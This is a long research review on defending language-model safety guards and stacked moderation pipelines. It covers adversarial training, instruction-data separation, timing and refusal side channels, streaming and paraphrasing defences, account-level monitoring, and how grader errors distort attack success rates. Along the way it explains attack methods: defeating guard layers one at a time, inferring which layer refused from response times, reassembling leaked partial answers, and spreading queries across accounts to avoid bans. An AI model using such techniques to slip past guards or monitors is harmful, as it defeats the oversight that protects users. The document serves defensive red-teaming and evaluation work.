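### Ordinary adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training fine-tunes a model on attacked examples with the correct labels. Kanwat tried it on Shieldstral, using hard labels (harmful or harmless) instead of the teacher's scores. In the simpler test with fixed decoys, about 1% of held-out attacks succeeded, roughly the same as with segment-max training.

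The resulting guard also caught 83% to 85% of ordinary harmful texts, compared with 46% to 47% after segment-max training, but it flagged 13% to 15% of harmless texts instead of 5%. Kanwat prefers segment-max training because it preserves the guard's existing behaviour, but that is a doubtful advantage when the guard misses more than half of harmful texts.

His other objection is stronger. The conventionally trained guard flagged only about 8% of harmless texts that had a harmful decoy attached, probably because each label described the original text and not what followed it. If so, a developer could combine the benefits of both methods by labelling every example according to its most harmful part. Kanwat didn't test this or run the adaptive search against the conventionally trained guard.

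Researchers have retrained judges of correctness in a similar way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judges approved responses containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. They had a language model answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, labelled it incorrect, and added the results to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge, Master-RM, almost never approved the ten marks and phrases they tested, although none appeared among the added examples.

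Master-RM also did well against the strings that Li and colleagues found with AdvJudge-Zero, but so did Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR, a judge trained from the same base model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples. The extra 20,000 examples therefore seem to have added little protection against strings from a different source.

### More attack examples can make a judge worse

Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge, their most vulnerable specialised judge, on strings found with other Llama models, then tested it on strings found with Qwen and Gemma models. Each string made up the whole response, and a question counted as a failure if any string worked on it.

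| Strings used in training | Wrong approvals with strings from other families |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| 265, sampled without regard to type | 32.3% |
| 265, with equal exposure to nine types | 10.0% |
| The 10 that worked on the most questions | 98.2% |
| 10 spread across the nine types | 4.0% |
| 50 spread as far as possible across the types | 99.9% |

Training without balancing the types of string eliminated wrong approvals with strings from the Llama family but did not reduce them with other strings. Two of the nine types accounted for 230 of the 265 strings, so the judge was rarely trained on the other seven. Using the same strings but giving each type equal exposure cut wrong approvals to 10.0%. Against 3,954 strings from a later search, the rate was 12.3% with balanced training and 31% with unbalanced training.

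The worst rows are more surprising, because training on some strings left the judge far easier to fool with others. Li and colleagues blame a lack of variety, since 41 of the 50 strings came from just two types. That explains why training might not help, but not why it would make the judge so much worse. The rows with strings spread across types come from single training runs, so their exact figures could change. On two Qwen-based judges, even the unbalanced training worked well, cutting one judge's wrong approvals from 98.3% to 0.4%.

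Li and colleagues also repeated their search on the retrained judges and found no string that worked. For Omni-Judge, this is weak evidence of resistance, because the same search on the original judge had found only 35 genuine strings, each of which worked on a single question. Unlike Kanwat's search, it also doesn't adjust its strings step by step to improve the score.

A better test came from reinforcement learning, in which a small model learned from the verdicts of a retrained Qwen judge. On one set of maths problems, the judge wrongly approved an average of 42 responses per training run, compared with 655 before retraining. Approvals of empty responses, an exploit the small model had found for itself, fell from 11,594 to 74 across both sets. The small model had only half a billion parameters, however, so it was a fairly weak attacker.

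### Separating instructions from data

Kanwat's boundary tokens come from research on assistants that read untrusted documents and may obey instructions hidden in them. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts the developer's instruction and the document in separate fields marked by reserved tokens, and removes imitations of those tokens from the document. It then trains the model on documents containing extra instructions, paired with answers that ignore them. On a Llama model, this cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to below 2%, but GCG, the gradient search, still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

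Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ teaches the model what to say but not what to avoid. They train the model on pairs of answers, making the one that follows the developer more likely and the one that follows the attacker less likely. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest optimised attack succeeded 8% of the time against SecAlign and 45% against StruQ.

This improvement probably matters less for a guard. An assistant can give so many possible answers that making the right one more likely may hardly affect a particular wrong one. A guard that chooses between "Yes" and "No" has

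$$P(\text{No}) = 1 - P(\text{Yes})$$

so raising the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9 automatically lowers the wrong one from 0.7 to 0.1. As Chen and colleagues note, encouraging the right prediction in a classifier is almost equivalent to discouraging the wrong one.

The early results also look less secure in later tests. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tried a wider range of tasks and reports success scores for GCG above 0.80 against StruQ and 0.72 against SecAlign on one benchmark. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. Six fixed types of attack together succeeded on 28.9% of examples, but a language model trained to attack the defended model succeeded on 94.0% given ten attempts at each. Their own defence cut that to 9.0%. It compares the model's answer, token by token, with what the original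 model would have said if the document had contained no attack.

That is a clean-copy target, which suits an assistant because it should carry on as if the hidden instruction weren't there. But a guard has to judge everything in the text, including the part the attacker added, so the same target creates the blind spot Kanwat found. Peng and colleagues also say their method doesn't apply when the user is the attacker, which is the usual situation for a guard facing jailbreaks.

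### Why resistance to known attacks doesn't carry over

In its ideal form, adversarial training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that minimise the damage from the worst possible attack:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x}, y)} \Big[ \max_{x \in C(\hat{x})} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) \Big]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the original text, $C(\hat{x})$ is the set of all versions of it that the attacker could write, $y$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. Finding the worst version of every example takes too long, so developers usually substitute a fixed list of attacks. Training then lowers the loss on that list and may also lower it on similar attacks. An adaptive attacker searches all of $C(\hat{x})$ after training, when $\theta$ can no longer change.

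Guards can do poorly even on new prompts that weren't adapted to them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guards, and all did worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the benchmarks to 33.8% on the new prompts.

Attacks aimed at the guard do more damage. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 detected every harmful prompt under standard GCG, but only 2% when the search also aimed to lower the guard's score. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 22%. The attacker had the guards' weights, so these figures describe a worst case for open guards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar pattern across other kinds of defence. Its attacks broke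 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

Developers can make a guard more resistant by letting the attacks change during training. *DARWIN* describes a program that disguises harmful prompts until the guard misjudges one, and the guard is then trained on that mistake. The program also disguises harmless prompts, so the guard doesn't learn to treat odd formatting as a sign of harm. *WARD* (2026) describes a similar method for agents that browse the web, in which an attacker rewrites its text to get past the latest version of the guard. Both methods still depend on how good the attacker used in training is.

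Kanwat's search could supply the training examples for such a loop, particularly attacks that put the forged task first, and each round of training would take minutes. He didn't test whether retraining the guard on the attacks that succeeded would stop the next search, and Li and colleagues also left repeated retraining for later work.

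## What can the rest of the pipeline do?

Developers can also make an attack harder to build or deliver without changing the guard. Researchers have recommended most of the measures below but tested few of them, so the case for each depends largely on which step of the attack it interrupts.

### Hiding which layer refused

STACK defeats the layers one at a time, which works only if the attacker can tell which layer stopped each prompt. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend making all refusals look alike. For example, the primary model could write the refusal when a guard blocks something. A reader at the library would then get the same sort of refusal whether a guard had blocked the exchange or the chatbot itself had refused.

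The imitation has to be close. Suppose the reader asks the chatbot to begin every reply with "marmalade quartet". If the chatbot declines the question, its apology may still begin with that phrase, while an apology written by a model that wasn't given the prompt won't. But a model that is given the prompt also receives any jailbreak in it, and might answer the question instead of refusing.

Response times can also reveal which layer blocked a prompt. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, put guards around a model that recommends responses to cyberattacks. A prompt blocked at the input got a response in about 0.5 seconds. One that passed every check took 10 to 15 seconds, because it needed three model calls in a row. They used one desktop-class machine, so faster hardware would narrow the gap, but a small gap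 can be enough. Differences of less than a millisecond have exposed encryption keys, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which discusses a security design for AI agents.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest running every stage even after an earlier one has flagged the prompt. This adds few model calls on ordinary traffic because blocks are rare. Koutidis and colleagues' guards wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless inputs, so running the remaining stages for it would have raised the total from 2,998 model calls to 3,000.

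Even if every stage runs, response times still differ. Suppose each of the two guards takes 0.5 seconds, and the primary model takes 1 second to refuse and 10 seconds to write a full answer. A blocked prompt then comes back after 2 seconds if the primary model refused and after 11 if it complied. The attacker can't tell which guard blocked the prompt, but can tell whether the jailbreak worked on the primary model. The standard remedy in *Operationalizing CaMeL* is to pad an operation to its longest possible running time. Only refusals would need padding, since a released answer already shows that nothing was blocked. Honest users who are refused would then wait as long as they would for the slowest answer.

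Making response times equal takes more compute in a cascade. Anthropic's production system sends about 5.5% of traffic to its second classifier. If that check delays the answer noticeably, the delay reveals that the first stage flagged the exchange. Sending everything to the second classifier would remove this signal, but it would run that classifier about 18 times as often and defeat the purpose of the cascade.

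Random delays add less overhead but protect less, because an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the times. A random delay with a standard deviation of 2 seconds adds only 0.2 seconds of uncertainty to the average of 100 repeats.

Developers also have a reason to disclose whether a classifier or the model refused a request. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, whose example uses Claude Opus 5.5, still describes a different format for each. A block by a classifier has its own stop reason and can name a policy category, such as "cyber", while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. The page advises customers to use this information to retry blocked requests on another Claude model, show users a suitable message and look for problems in their own prompts. If all refusals looked the same, a customer's software couldn't easily tell a classifier's false alarm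 from the model declining. This would matter more while Anthropic accepts extra false alarms on cybersecurity. A company could disclose the reason only to customers it has verified, though an attacker might pass the verification or take over a verified account.

McKenzie and colleagues didn't test uniform refusals, so it is unclear how much protection they would add. In the transfer version of STACK, the attacker couldn't tell which layer had refused, but the attack still succeeded on a third of the weapons requests. An attacker may also have another way past one layer, such as the human-written jailbreak that Davies and colleagues used against the primary model's refusals. If such a jailbreak is reliable, the attacker can infer that most of the remaining refusals come from the guard, even if all refusals look the same. Uniform refusals should therefore help most when every layer is hard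 to get past.

### Closing other routes to the guard

Restricting access to the guard interrupts an earlier step of the attack, the search for text that fools it. Withholding the guard's weights isn't enough if the same company sells the guard as a separate moderation service, because an attacker can then test text on it without going through the primary model.

Prefilling, a feature that lets the user write the beginning of the primary model's answer, can have a similar effect. An attacker can use it to send text to an output classifier without getting the model to copy that text. McKenzie and colleagues assumed that their attacker could not use prefilling, because a developer could easily disable it.

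Processor time gives a rough idea of how much direct access to an output guard helps an attacker. One search took about 1 hour when the attacker could run the guard directly and see its scores. Another took 4.2 hours when every candidate had to pass through the primary model and the attacker saw only whether the answer was blocked. The two searches differed in other ways and attacked different guards, so the ratio is only a guide. Removing direct access would also affect customers who use moderation services to check their own products.

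None of this helps if the guard is a public model that the attacker can recognise. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) describes a method for identifying a guard from outside, using prompts designed to affect one particular guard. The method worked in tests with four candidate guards. An attacker who has identified a public guard can download it and search for a perturbation on their own computer, out of the developer's sight. The paper leaves identifying fully proprietary guards to later work.

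To hinder attackers who train an imitation of a private guard, *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* suggests withholding or blurring the responses to suspicious queries and changing the guard's policy over time, so that the imitation becomes outdated. With a changing policy, a customer's request might succeed one week and fail the next.

Randomness could disrupt the search in a similar way. Davies and colleagues report a preliminary finding from Anthropic that randomly using one of two similarly trained classifiers may make the system more robust, even though each is vulnerable on its own. Their search compares the classifier's verdicts on candidate texts, and that comparison is less informative if the verdicts may come from different classifiers. Randomness helps less once an attacker has found a string that works. A string that always fools one classifier and never the other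 would get through half the time, and would have a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts.

### Checking the answer while the model writes it

An output guard that waits for the whole answer keeps the user waiting too. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) writes the total delay as

$$L = T_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{out}} + 2T_{\text{net}}$$

where the first three terms are the times taken by the input guard, the primary model and the output guard, and $T_{\text{net}}$ is the network delay for reaching each guard when it runs as an outside service. The paper cites measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guards. The largest term is often $T_{\text{model}}$. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 20 seconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and without streaming the user sees nothing until then.

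A streaming guard reads the answer as the primary model writes it. If $s(r_{1:t})$ is the guard's score for the first $t$ tokens of answer $r$, and $c$ is its cut-off, then

$$f_G(r) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad s(r_{1:t}) > c \ \text{ for any } t$$

Suppose the library's chatbot writes "It was the doctor. Marmalade quartet." A guard might score the first sentence at 0.95 and the whole reply at 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.5, a guard that scores only the finished reply passes it, while a streaming guard blocks it before "Marmalade quartet" appears.

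Streaming therefore defeats text that has to come after the harmful content, as in STACK's transfer attack, though McKenzie and colleagues tested no streaming guards. This reasoning doesn't apply to a perturbation at the start of the answer, as in PRP, because every partial answer would contain it. It would have to keep the score below the cut-off at every check instead of once, which is probably harder, but the PRP experiments didn't test this either. Streaming has no such advantage against text in the prompt, which an exchange classifier reads before any of the answer.

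Some harmful text may also reach the user before the guard reacts. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) explains that guards trained on complete answers tend to stop harmful ones late, because they judge better with more of the text. McKenzie and colleagues warn of an attack they didn't test, in which an attacker could collect the beginnings of blocked answers over several queries and piece together much of the full answer. If 30 words escape each time, a 600-word answer takes at least 20 queries, and the primary model has to resume in the right place.

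Success rates can leave out such leaks. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the guard flagged the answer at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attacks' success.

Anthropic's documentation shows that a blocked response can include text from before the block. Until the customer removes or rephrases the refused turn, further requests in the same conversation will keep failing. This stops a user from simply asking the model to carry on, but not from starting again in a new conversation.

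A buffer can reduce the leak. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks each sentence while the primary model writes the next, and releases only the sentences that pass. The user waits about one sentence longer. A sentence also gives the guard more meaning to judge than a single token does, but a harmful answer made of harmless-looking sentences could still get through.

The guard could also try to predict where the answer is going. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are, and reports more timely blocks and fewer missed harmful answers than with a comparable streaming guard. But a harmless answer can begin like a harmful one. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming guards over-refuse on sensitive but harmless subjects and protect less well against jailbreaks because they haven't seen the rest of the answer.

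Streaming also makes it harder to keep refusals uniform. If an answer breaks off halfway, the attacker learns that the prompt passed the input guard, the primary model complied and a later check blocked the answer. Holding back one sentence doesn't hide this, so a developer who wants to hide which layer refused has to hold back the whole answer and lose the speed of streaming.

### Rewriting the text on its way to the guard

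A perturbation that a search has tuned token by token may stop working if its wording changes, so the developer could have another model paraphrase the answer and give the paraphrase to the output guard. The user could still receive the original answer, so paraphrasing wouldn't reduce its quality, but the guard would be checking a different text from the one the user reads. If the paraphrase left out the doctor's name, the guard would miss the spoiler.

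Rewriting the prompt interrupts PRP earlier, because the primary model can only copy the string it receives. But rewriting can also change what an honest user asked for, especially if the prompt contains code or a passage to proofread.

Suppose a rewriter leaves each token unchanged 90% of the time, independently of the others. A 20-token perturbation then survives intact in

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

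or 12% of attempts. That looks like good protection against one attempt, but if the rewriter makes new random choices each time, at least one of 40 attempts would preserve the string more than 99% of the time. Damaged copies may work as well. A rewriter may also preserve much more than 90% of a string that it can't interpret, by copying it token by token as the primary model does in PRP.

Rewriting should do less against attacks that depend on meaning. A persuasive request remains persuasive when reworded, and a faithful paraphrase of a forged task may still read like a task for the guard. The rewriter also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to give the rewriter instructions.

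In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) describe rewriters that remove irrelevant text from the beginning and end of prompts. They argue that this defeats simple prefix and suffix attacks because jailbreaks depend on exact words or tokens. But their own attack bypassed the rewriter through a flaw in the surrounding software that let them inject code. They then changed the guard's decision with Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory. An attacker with only a chat window normally can't do this, but each added component is still more software to secure.

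Apparently no one has published a test of whether rewriting stops a perturbation that a primary model relays to a guard. McKenzie and colleagues mention paraphrasing as a possible defence but didn't include it in their pipeline. Banerjee and colleagues' attack bypassed the rewriter, so its success doesn't show whether rewriting would have worked. A useful test would repeat PRP with a rewriter in place and let the attacker adapt to it.

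Attackers can't persuade fixed rules, but fixed rules cover fewer attacks. Koutidis and colleagues added a filter that reverses four kinds of disguise, including invisible characters and letters from another alphabet. It caught all 50 disguised prompts, blocked none of 1,000 harmless log entries, and needed no model calls. However, those prompts used the same four disguises the filter was designed to reverse, and it can't detect an attack written in ordinary text. Adding it to the guards raised detection only from 94.5% to 95%.

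The same system used a stricter measure on the primary model's output. The model has to choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address, instead of writing commands itself. A program checks the details before building the command. An output like this has no place for a PRP-style string. The attacker can still try to make the model choose the wrong action or target, but has far less opportunity to pass text to the next component. This defence suits pipelines in which one model passes only a decision to the next component, but a chatbot can't use it for its answers because users want free text.

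### Watching many queries at once

Monitoring across queries interrupts the search for an attack. The 660,000 queries that Davies and colleagues sent to defeat Anthropic's guards set off many flags. STACK is also conspicuous because, judging by the published settings, a single search for its first string could send about 260,000 prompts.

Ordinary users are blocked far less often, about once in 2,000 queries on the system that Cunningham and colleagues measured. If half of the 660,000 queries set off a flag and the company banned each account after 50 flags, the attacker would need 6,600 accounts. The company would also have to notice when many accounts send similar prompts, or an attacker could divide the work among them.

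The same limit could be unfair to some honest users. A biologist whose harmless questions set off the guard 5% of the time would reach 50 flags after about 1,000 queries. A person would need to review such cases before a ban, which costs money and requires company staff to read private conversations.

A transferred attack is much harder to spot. STACK's transfer version needs at most 40 queries for each harmful request, so an attacker with one request would stay below the limit of 50 flags. A monitor that tracks the rate of flags as well as the total could still detect 40 blocks in a row, which would be very unlikely at a normal rate of one in 2,000. But some of the refusals may come from the primary model, and a monitor that counts only the guard's flags would miss those.

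There is little public evidence from deployed systems. Davies and colleagues used accounts exempt from bans, so they couldn't measure how soon a company would ban a standard account. They recommend borrowing from ordinary cybersecurity by combining immediate checks with later analysis, drawing on several sources of data, and designing the system to withstand some individual failures. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many queries an attacker could send in such a search before being detected.

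Monitoring also does little against an adversarial string that already exists. If someone gets one from another attacker and it works on their first attempt, the guard doesn't flag it, and banning the account after a later attempt can't take back the answer.

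## How can anyone tell whether a stacked defence works?

A study of an attack or a defence can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read. Most researchers therefore use another language model, the grader, to decide which answers count as successes. Like the guard, the grader judges answers that the attacker has influenced, so the attack may mislead it too.

Suppose the library tests its pipeline against "marmalade quartet", the phrase that gets any reply past the spoiler guard. If the phrase also works on the grader, the grader counts every successful attack as failed, and the library concludes that its pipeline is safe. Using the spoiler guard as the grader would be worse, because every answer that reaches a reader has already passed that guard. The measured attack success rate would be zero however many spoilers got through.

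McKenzie and colleagues took two precautions when they tested STACK. They showed their grader, GPT-4o, the original harmful request instead of the attacker's altered prompt. They also used a program to remove the string meant for the output classifier from the start of each answer before grading. The program removed only the part that the primary model had copied exactly, so if the model made a copying mistake, the rest of the string stayed in. Any leftover text probably lowered STACK's measured success rate, because the researchers had searched for a string that would make harmful text look harmless.

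Even ordinary sentences can mislead a judge. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) put a polite refusal in front of answers that judges had correctly called harmful. This changed 39% to 88% of the verdicts from three small chat models, but only 0.4% of those from the HarmBench classifier, a model fine-tuned for grading. However, a gradient search on that classifier's weights fooled it on 21 of 30 answers.

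### How often graders are wrong

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the kind of answers that attack studies produce. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, both unaltered and with four attacks, including Best-of-N with up to 10,000 tries per request. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 to 5 for how far the model had complied, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Four judges labelled the same answers.

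The researchers expected judging to become harder when attacks distort the text of an answer, when answers come from models with different styles, and when the subject is something like subtle propaganda rather than explicit violence. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, the judges averaged less than 60%. The effects also combined unpredictably. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for a Llama model to 58% for a larger Gemma model.

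These figures describe hard cases. To reduce labelling, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only the answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept StrongREJECT's mistakes, which similar judges may share. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) got much better results on 400 answers that included refusals. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of them, and a version of StrongREJECT on 89.5%. Both also did well on a second set of 330 answers without refusals, so the missing refusals can't fully explain the near-chance results.

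A grader that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports if real successes are rare. By the counts in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people considered 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmless, or 78%. (The paper attaches its percentages the other way round, but it also says that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.) The reported success rate is

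$$q = \pi r + (1 - \pi) f$$

where $\pi$ is the true rate, $r$ is the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises, and $f$ is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated grading with 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest. If an attack really succeeds 1% of the time, such a grader reports 3%, and three quarters of those successes are false. If the attack succeeds 50% of the time, the grader reports 39%. The same grader therefore makes a strong pipeline look weaker than it is and a weak one look stronger.

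Repeated attempts make false successes more common if one success is enough. With 40 attempts and a 2.3% chance of a false success each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to fail on

$$1 - 0.977^{40} \approx 0.61$$

or 61% of requests, if the grader's mistakes were independent. A guard reduces this problem, because its fixed refusals are easy to grade and only released answers can produce a false success. Best-of-N relies on repeated attempts more than the other attacks do. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, it had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's mistakes and the lowest afterwards.

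Having several judges vote did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. When all the other judges got an answer wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### What counts as a success

Studies also differ in what they ask the grader to look for. Suppose the library sends its pipeline 100 disguised requests for the murderer's name. The guard blocks 40 replies. Of the 60 that get through, 20 are apologies, 25 are vague or off topic, and 15 name the doctor.

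| Measure of success | Replies counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The guard lets the reply through | 60 | 60% |
| The reply contains no refusal phrase | 40 | 40% |
| The reply gives the forbidden information | 15 | 15% |

The first measure is useful for finding weaknesses in the guard, but of little use for judging what an attacker gains. The PRP experiments used the second, which takes few resources and is easy to repeat. However, it counts nonsense as a success and can miss a harmful answer that opens with an apology.

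The third measure needs a rubric. StrongREJECT's rubric scores refusals zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are. McKenzie and colleagues counted only answers that scored 5 out of 5 on both, and they found this stricter than searching for refusal phrases. A convincing answer can still be wrong, so even a strict rubric may overstate what an attacker could do with it.

The measured success rate depends on the grader, even when the question stays the same. In Gao's test of 596 answers, a majority of human annotators considered about 45% harmful. The precision and recall that Gao reports imply success rates of 53% with the HarmBench classifier, 36% with Phi-3.5-mini, 8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 3% with Qwen2.5-3B. A developer could appear to cut the attack success rate from 53% to 3% just by switching graders. Gao didn't tune the chat models' instructions, so better wording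 might narrow the range. But *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two more recent open guards also disagreed as graders, giving success rates about 30% apart on the answers of two models.

Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, close to the human figure. Qwen2.5-7B mainly errs by missing harmful answers, so its reported rate of 8.4% is already too low, and the correction lowers it further to 7.9%.

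### Which requests the rate includes

A success rate also depends on its denominator. To measure how easily added text fools a judge, Gao counted only the harmful answers that the judge had caught before the attack. The table compares that measure with the share of all harmful answers missed, which can be calculated from the published figures. An answer counts as missed after the attack if any of four harmless additions, including the polite refusal, fooled the judge.

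| Judge | Caught before the attack, of about 270 | Share of those that the attack got through | All harmful answers missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 3% | 3% → 6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 57% | 35% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83% | 83% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 100% | 94% → 100% |

Qwen2.5-3B caught hardly any harmful answers even before the attack, so its misses rose by only six points. That small change in the last column makes it look almost as robust as the HarmBench classifier, although it looks the most fragile in the third column, where the attack succeeds every time. The attack did the most damage to Phi-3.5-mini, which let through about 100 more harmful answers.

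Kanwat's low success rates against retrained guards have the same limitation, because they leave out harmful texts that the guard misses without any attack. A study should therefore report the guard's misses among all harmful texts, with and without the attack.

### Comparing guards at the same rate of over-refusal

A guard that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Success rates are therefore comparable only if the guards refuse harmless requests equally often. If a guard gives text $x$ a score $s(x)$, the tester can choose the cut-off $c$ so that

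$$P\big(s(x) > c \mid x \text{ is harmless}\big) = \alpha$$

for the same $\alpha$ in every system, as McKenzie and colleagues did with $\alpha$ at 15%. The rates have to match for whole pipelines, since two guards that each refuse 10% of harmless requests can together refuse anything from 10% to 20%.

The guard that performs best when 15% of harmless prompts are blocked may not be best at a rate that customers would accept. Measuring a low rate also requires many harmless prompts. If a guard blocks none of 500, its true rate could still be about 0.6%, more than ten times the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on its production system. Many test frameworks don't include a test for over-refusal. Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaLLM*, compared their framework with four others and found that none of the four had one.

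### Ten guards on 1,445 prompts

Young didn't match the guards' rates of over-refusal when he tested ten open guards in November 2025. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that let everything through would have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The table shows the harmful prompts separately, and it gives ranges because the published totals don't show how each guard did on the 10 new harmless prompts.

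| Guard | Errors on harmless prompts | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 9% | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3% | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 36% | 60.9% → 51.0% | 58–59% → 47–55% |

Qwen3Guard-8B's drop is real, since it caught about nine in ten of the public harmful prompts but only about a third of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B did badly on both sets, and its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

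Young suggests that guards may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. He also wrote the new prompts to hide their purpose behind professional language, and some are debatable. One asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question with plenty of harmless answers. Even if two annotators agree on a label for such a prompt, an input classifier that lets it through hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

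The smaller Llama Guard caught 58% of all harmful prompts and the larger one only 22%, but most of that gap comes from the smaller guard blocking more of everything. It also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts. If the larger guard blocked a random third of the prompts it now lets through, it would have about the same rate of false alarms and would catch 48% of harmful prompts. Lowering the larger guard's cut-off would probably work better than random blocking, and might eliminate the smaller guard's advantage.

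### Why fixed attacks overstate security

New prompts are a better test than public ones, but Young's were still a fixed list. Most safety benchmarks use attacks collected beforehand, as Jain, Hartmann and Li note in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Such a test measures the average success rate of the listed attacks, but an attacker needs only the best attack they can find. If 10 of 1,000 listed attacks work on a pipeline, the test reports a 1% success rate, even though an attacker who discovers one of those ten can use it every time.

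*The Attacker Moves Second* shows how much more often attacks can succeed when they are adapted to the defence. Two of the 12 defences it examines help a model follow its user instead of instructions hidden in a document, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but a search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The paper also tests four detectors of such hidden instructions, and the search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

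That search had access to each detector's confidence score, which ordinary users can't see. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. A company needs to know both, because a defence that fails after five queries is much worse than one that fails after 500,000, especially if the company bans accounts.

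People found attacks that the search missed. In one competition, more than 500 participants collectively broke every defence they faced, while the search succeeded in 69% of cases on a selected subset. Hundreds of people trying different ideas make for a demanding test, but a popular chatbot faces far more people than that.

A failed attack is weak evidence of security if the attack was badly built. Beyer and colleagues raised the success rate of GCG, the gradient search, by up to 28% on one model just by correcting how the software split text into tokens. Even when a well-built attack fails, the testers may have missed another that works.

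### A test protocol for a pipeline

A sound test would include these steps:

1. Decide in advance what counts as a harmful answer, what the attacker can see, and how many queries they can send before the company would ban them.
2. Set the cut-offs using harmless conversations like those the pipeline will handle. Measure over-refusal for the whole pipeline on a separate set.
3. Send the harmful requests without an attack, with the guards on and then off.
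4. Give the attackers the full design. Let people and automated searches attack the assembled pipeline, using different requests from those in the final test.
5. Run the finished attack prompts with the guards on and off, to separate what the guards stop from what the primary model refuses.
6. Remove the attack text before grading, and use a grader unrelated to the guards. Have people check a random sample of its verdicts for each attack and subject.
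7. Report the success rate over all harmful requests, for several numbers of attempts, together with the over-refusal rate and the cost of the attack.

The human check in step 6 has to include reported failures, because checking successes alone can lower a success rate but never raise it. *The Attacker Moves Second* verified its successes by hand, and Schwinn and colleagues had people label only flagged answers. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence, took a better approach. It had three people label a random sample of 50 answers for each type of attack, then chose the grader that agreed best with the majority.

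A small sample can still miss rare mistakes. Suppose a grader reports 20 successes and 980 failures, but 10 of those failures are really successes. The true number of successes is then 30 instead of 20, but a random sample of 50 reported failures has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 10 mistakes.
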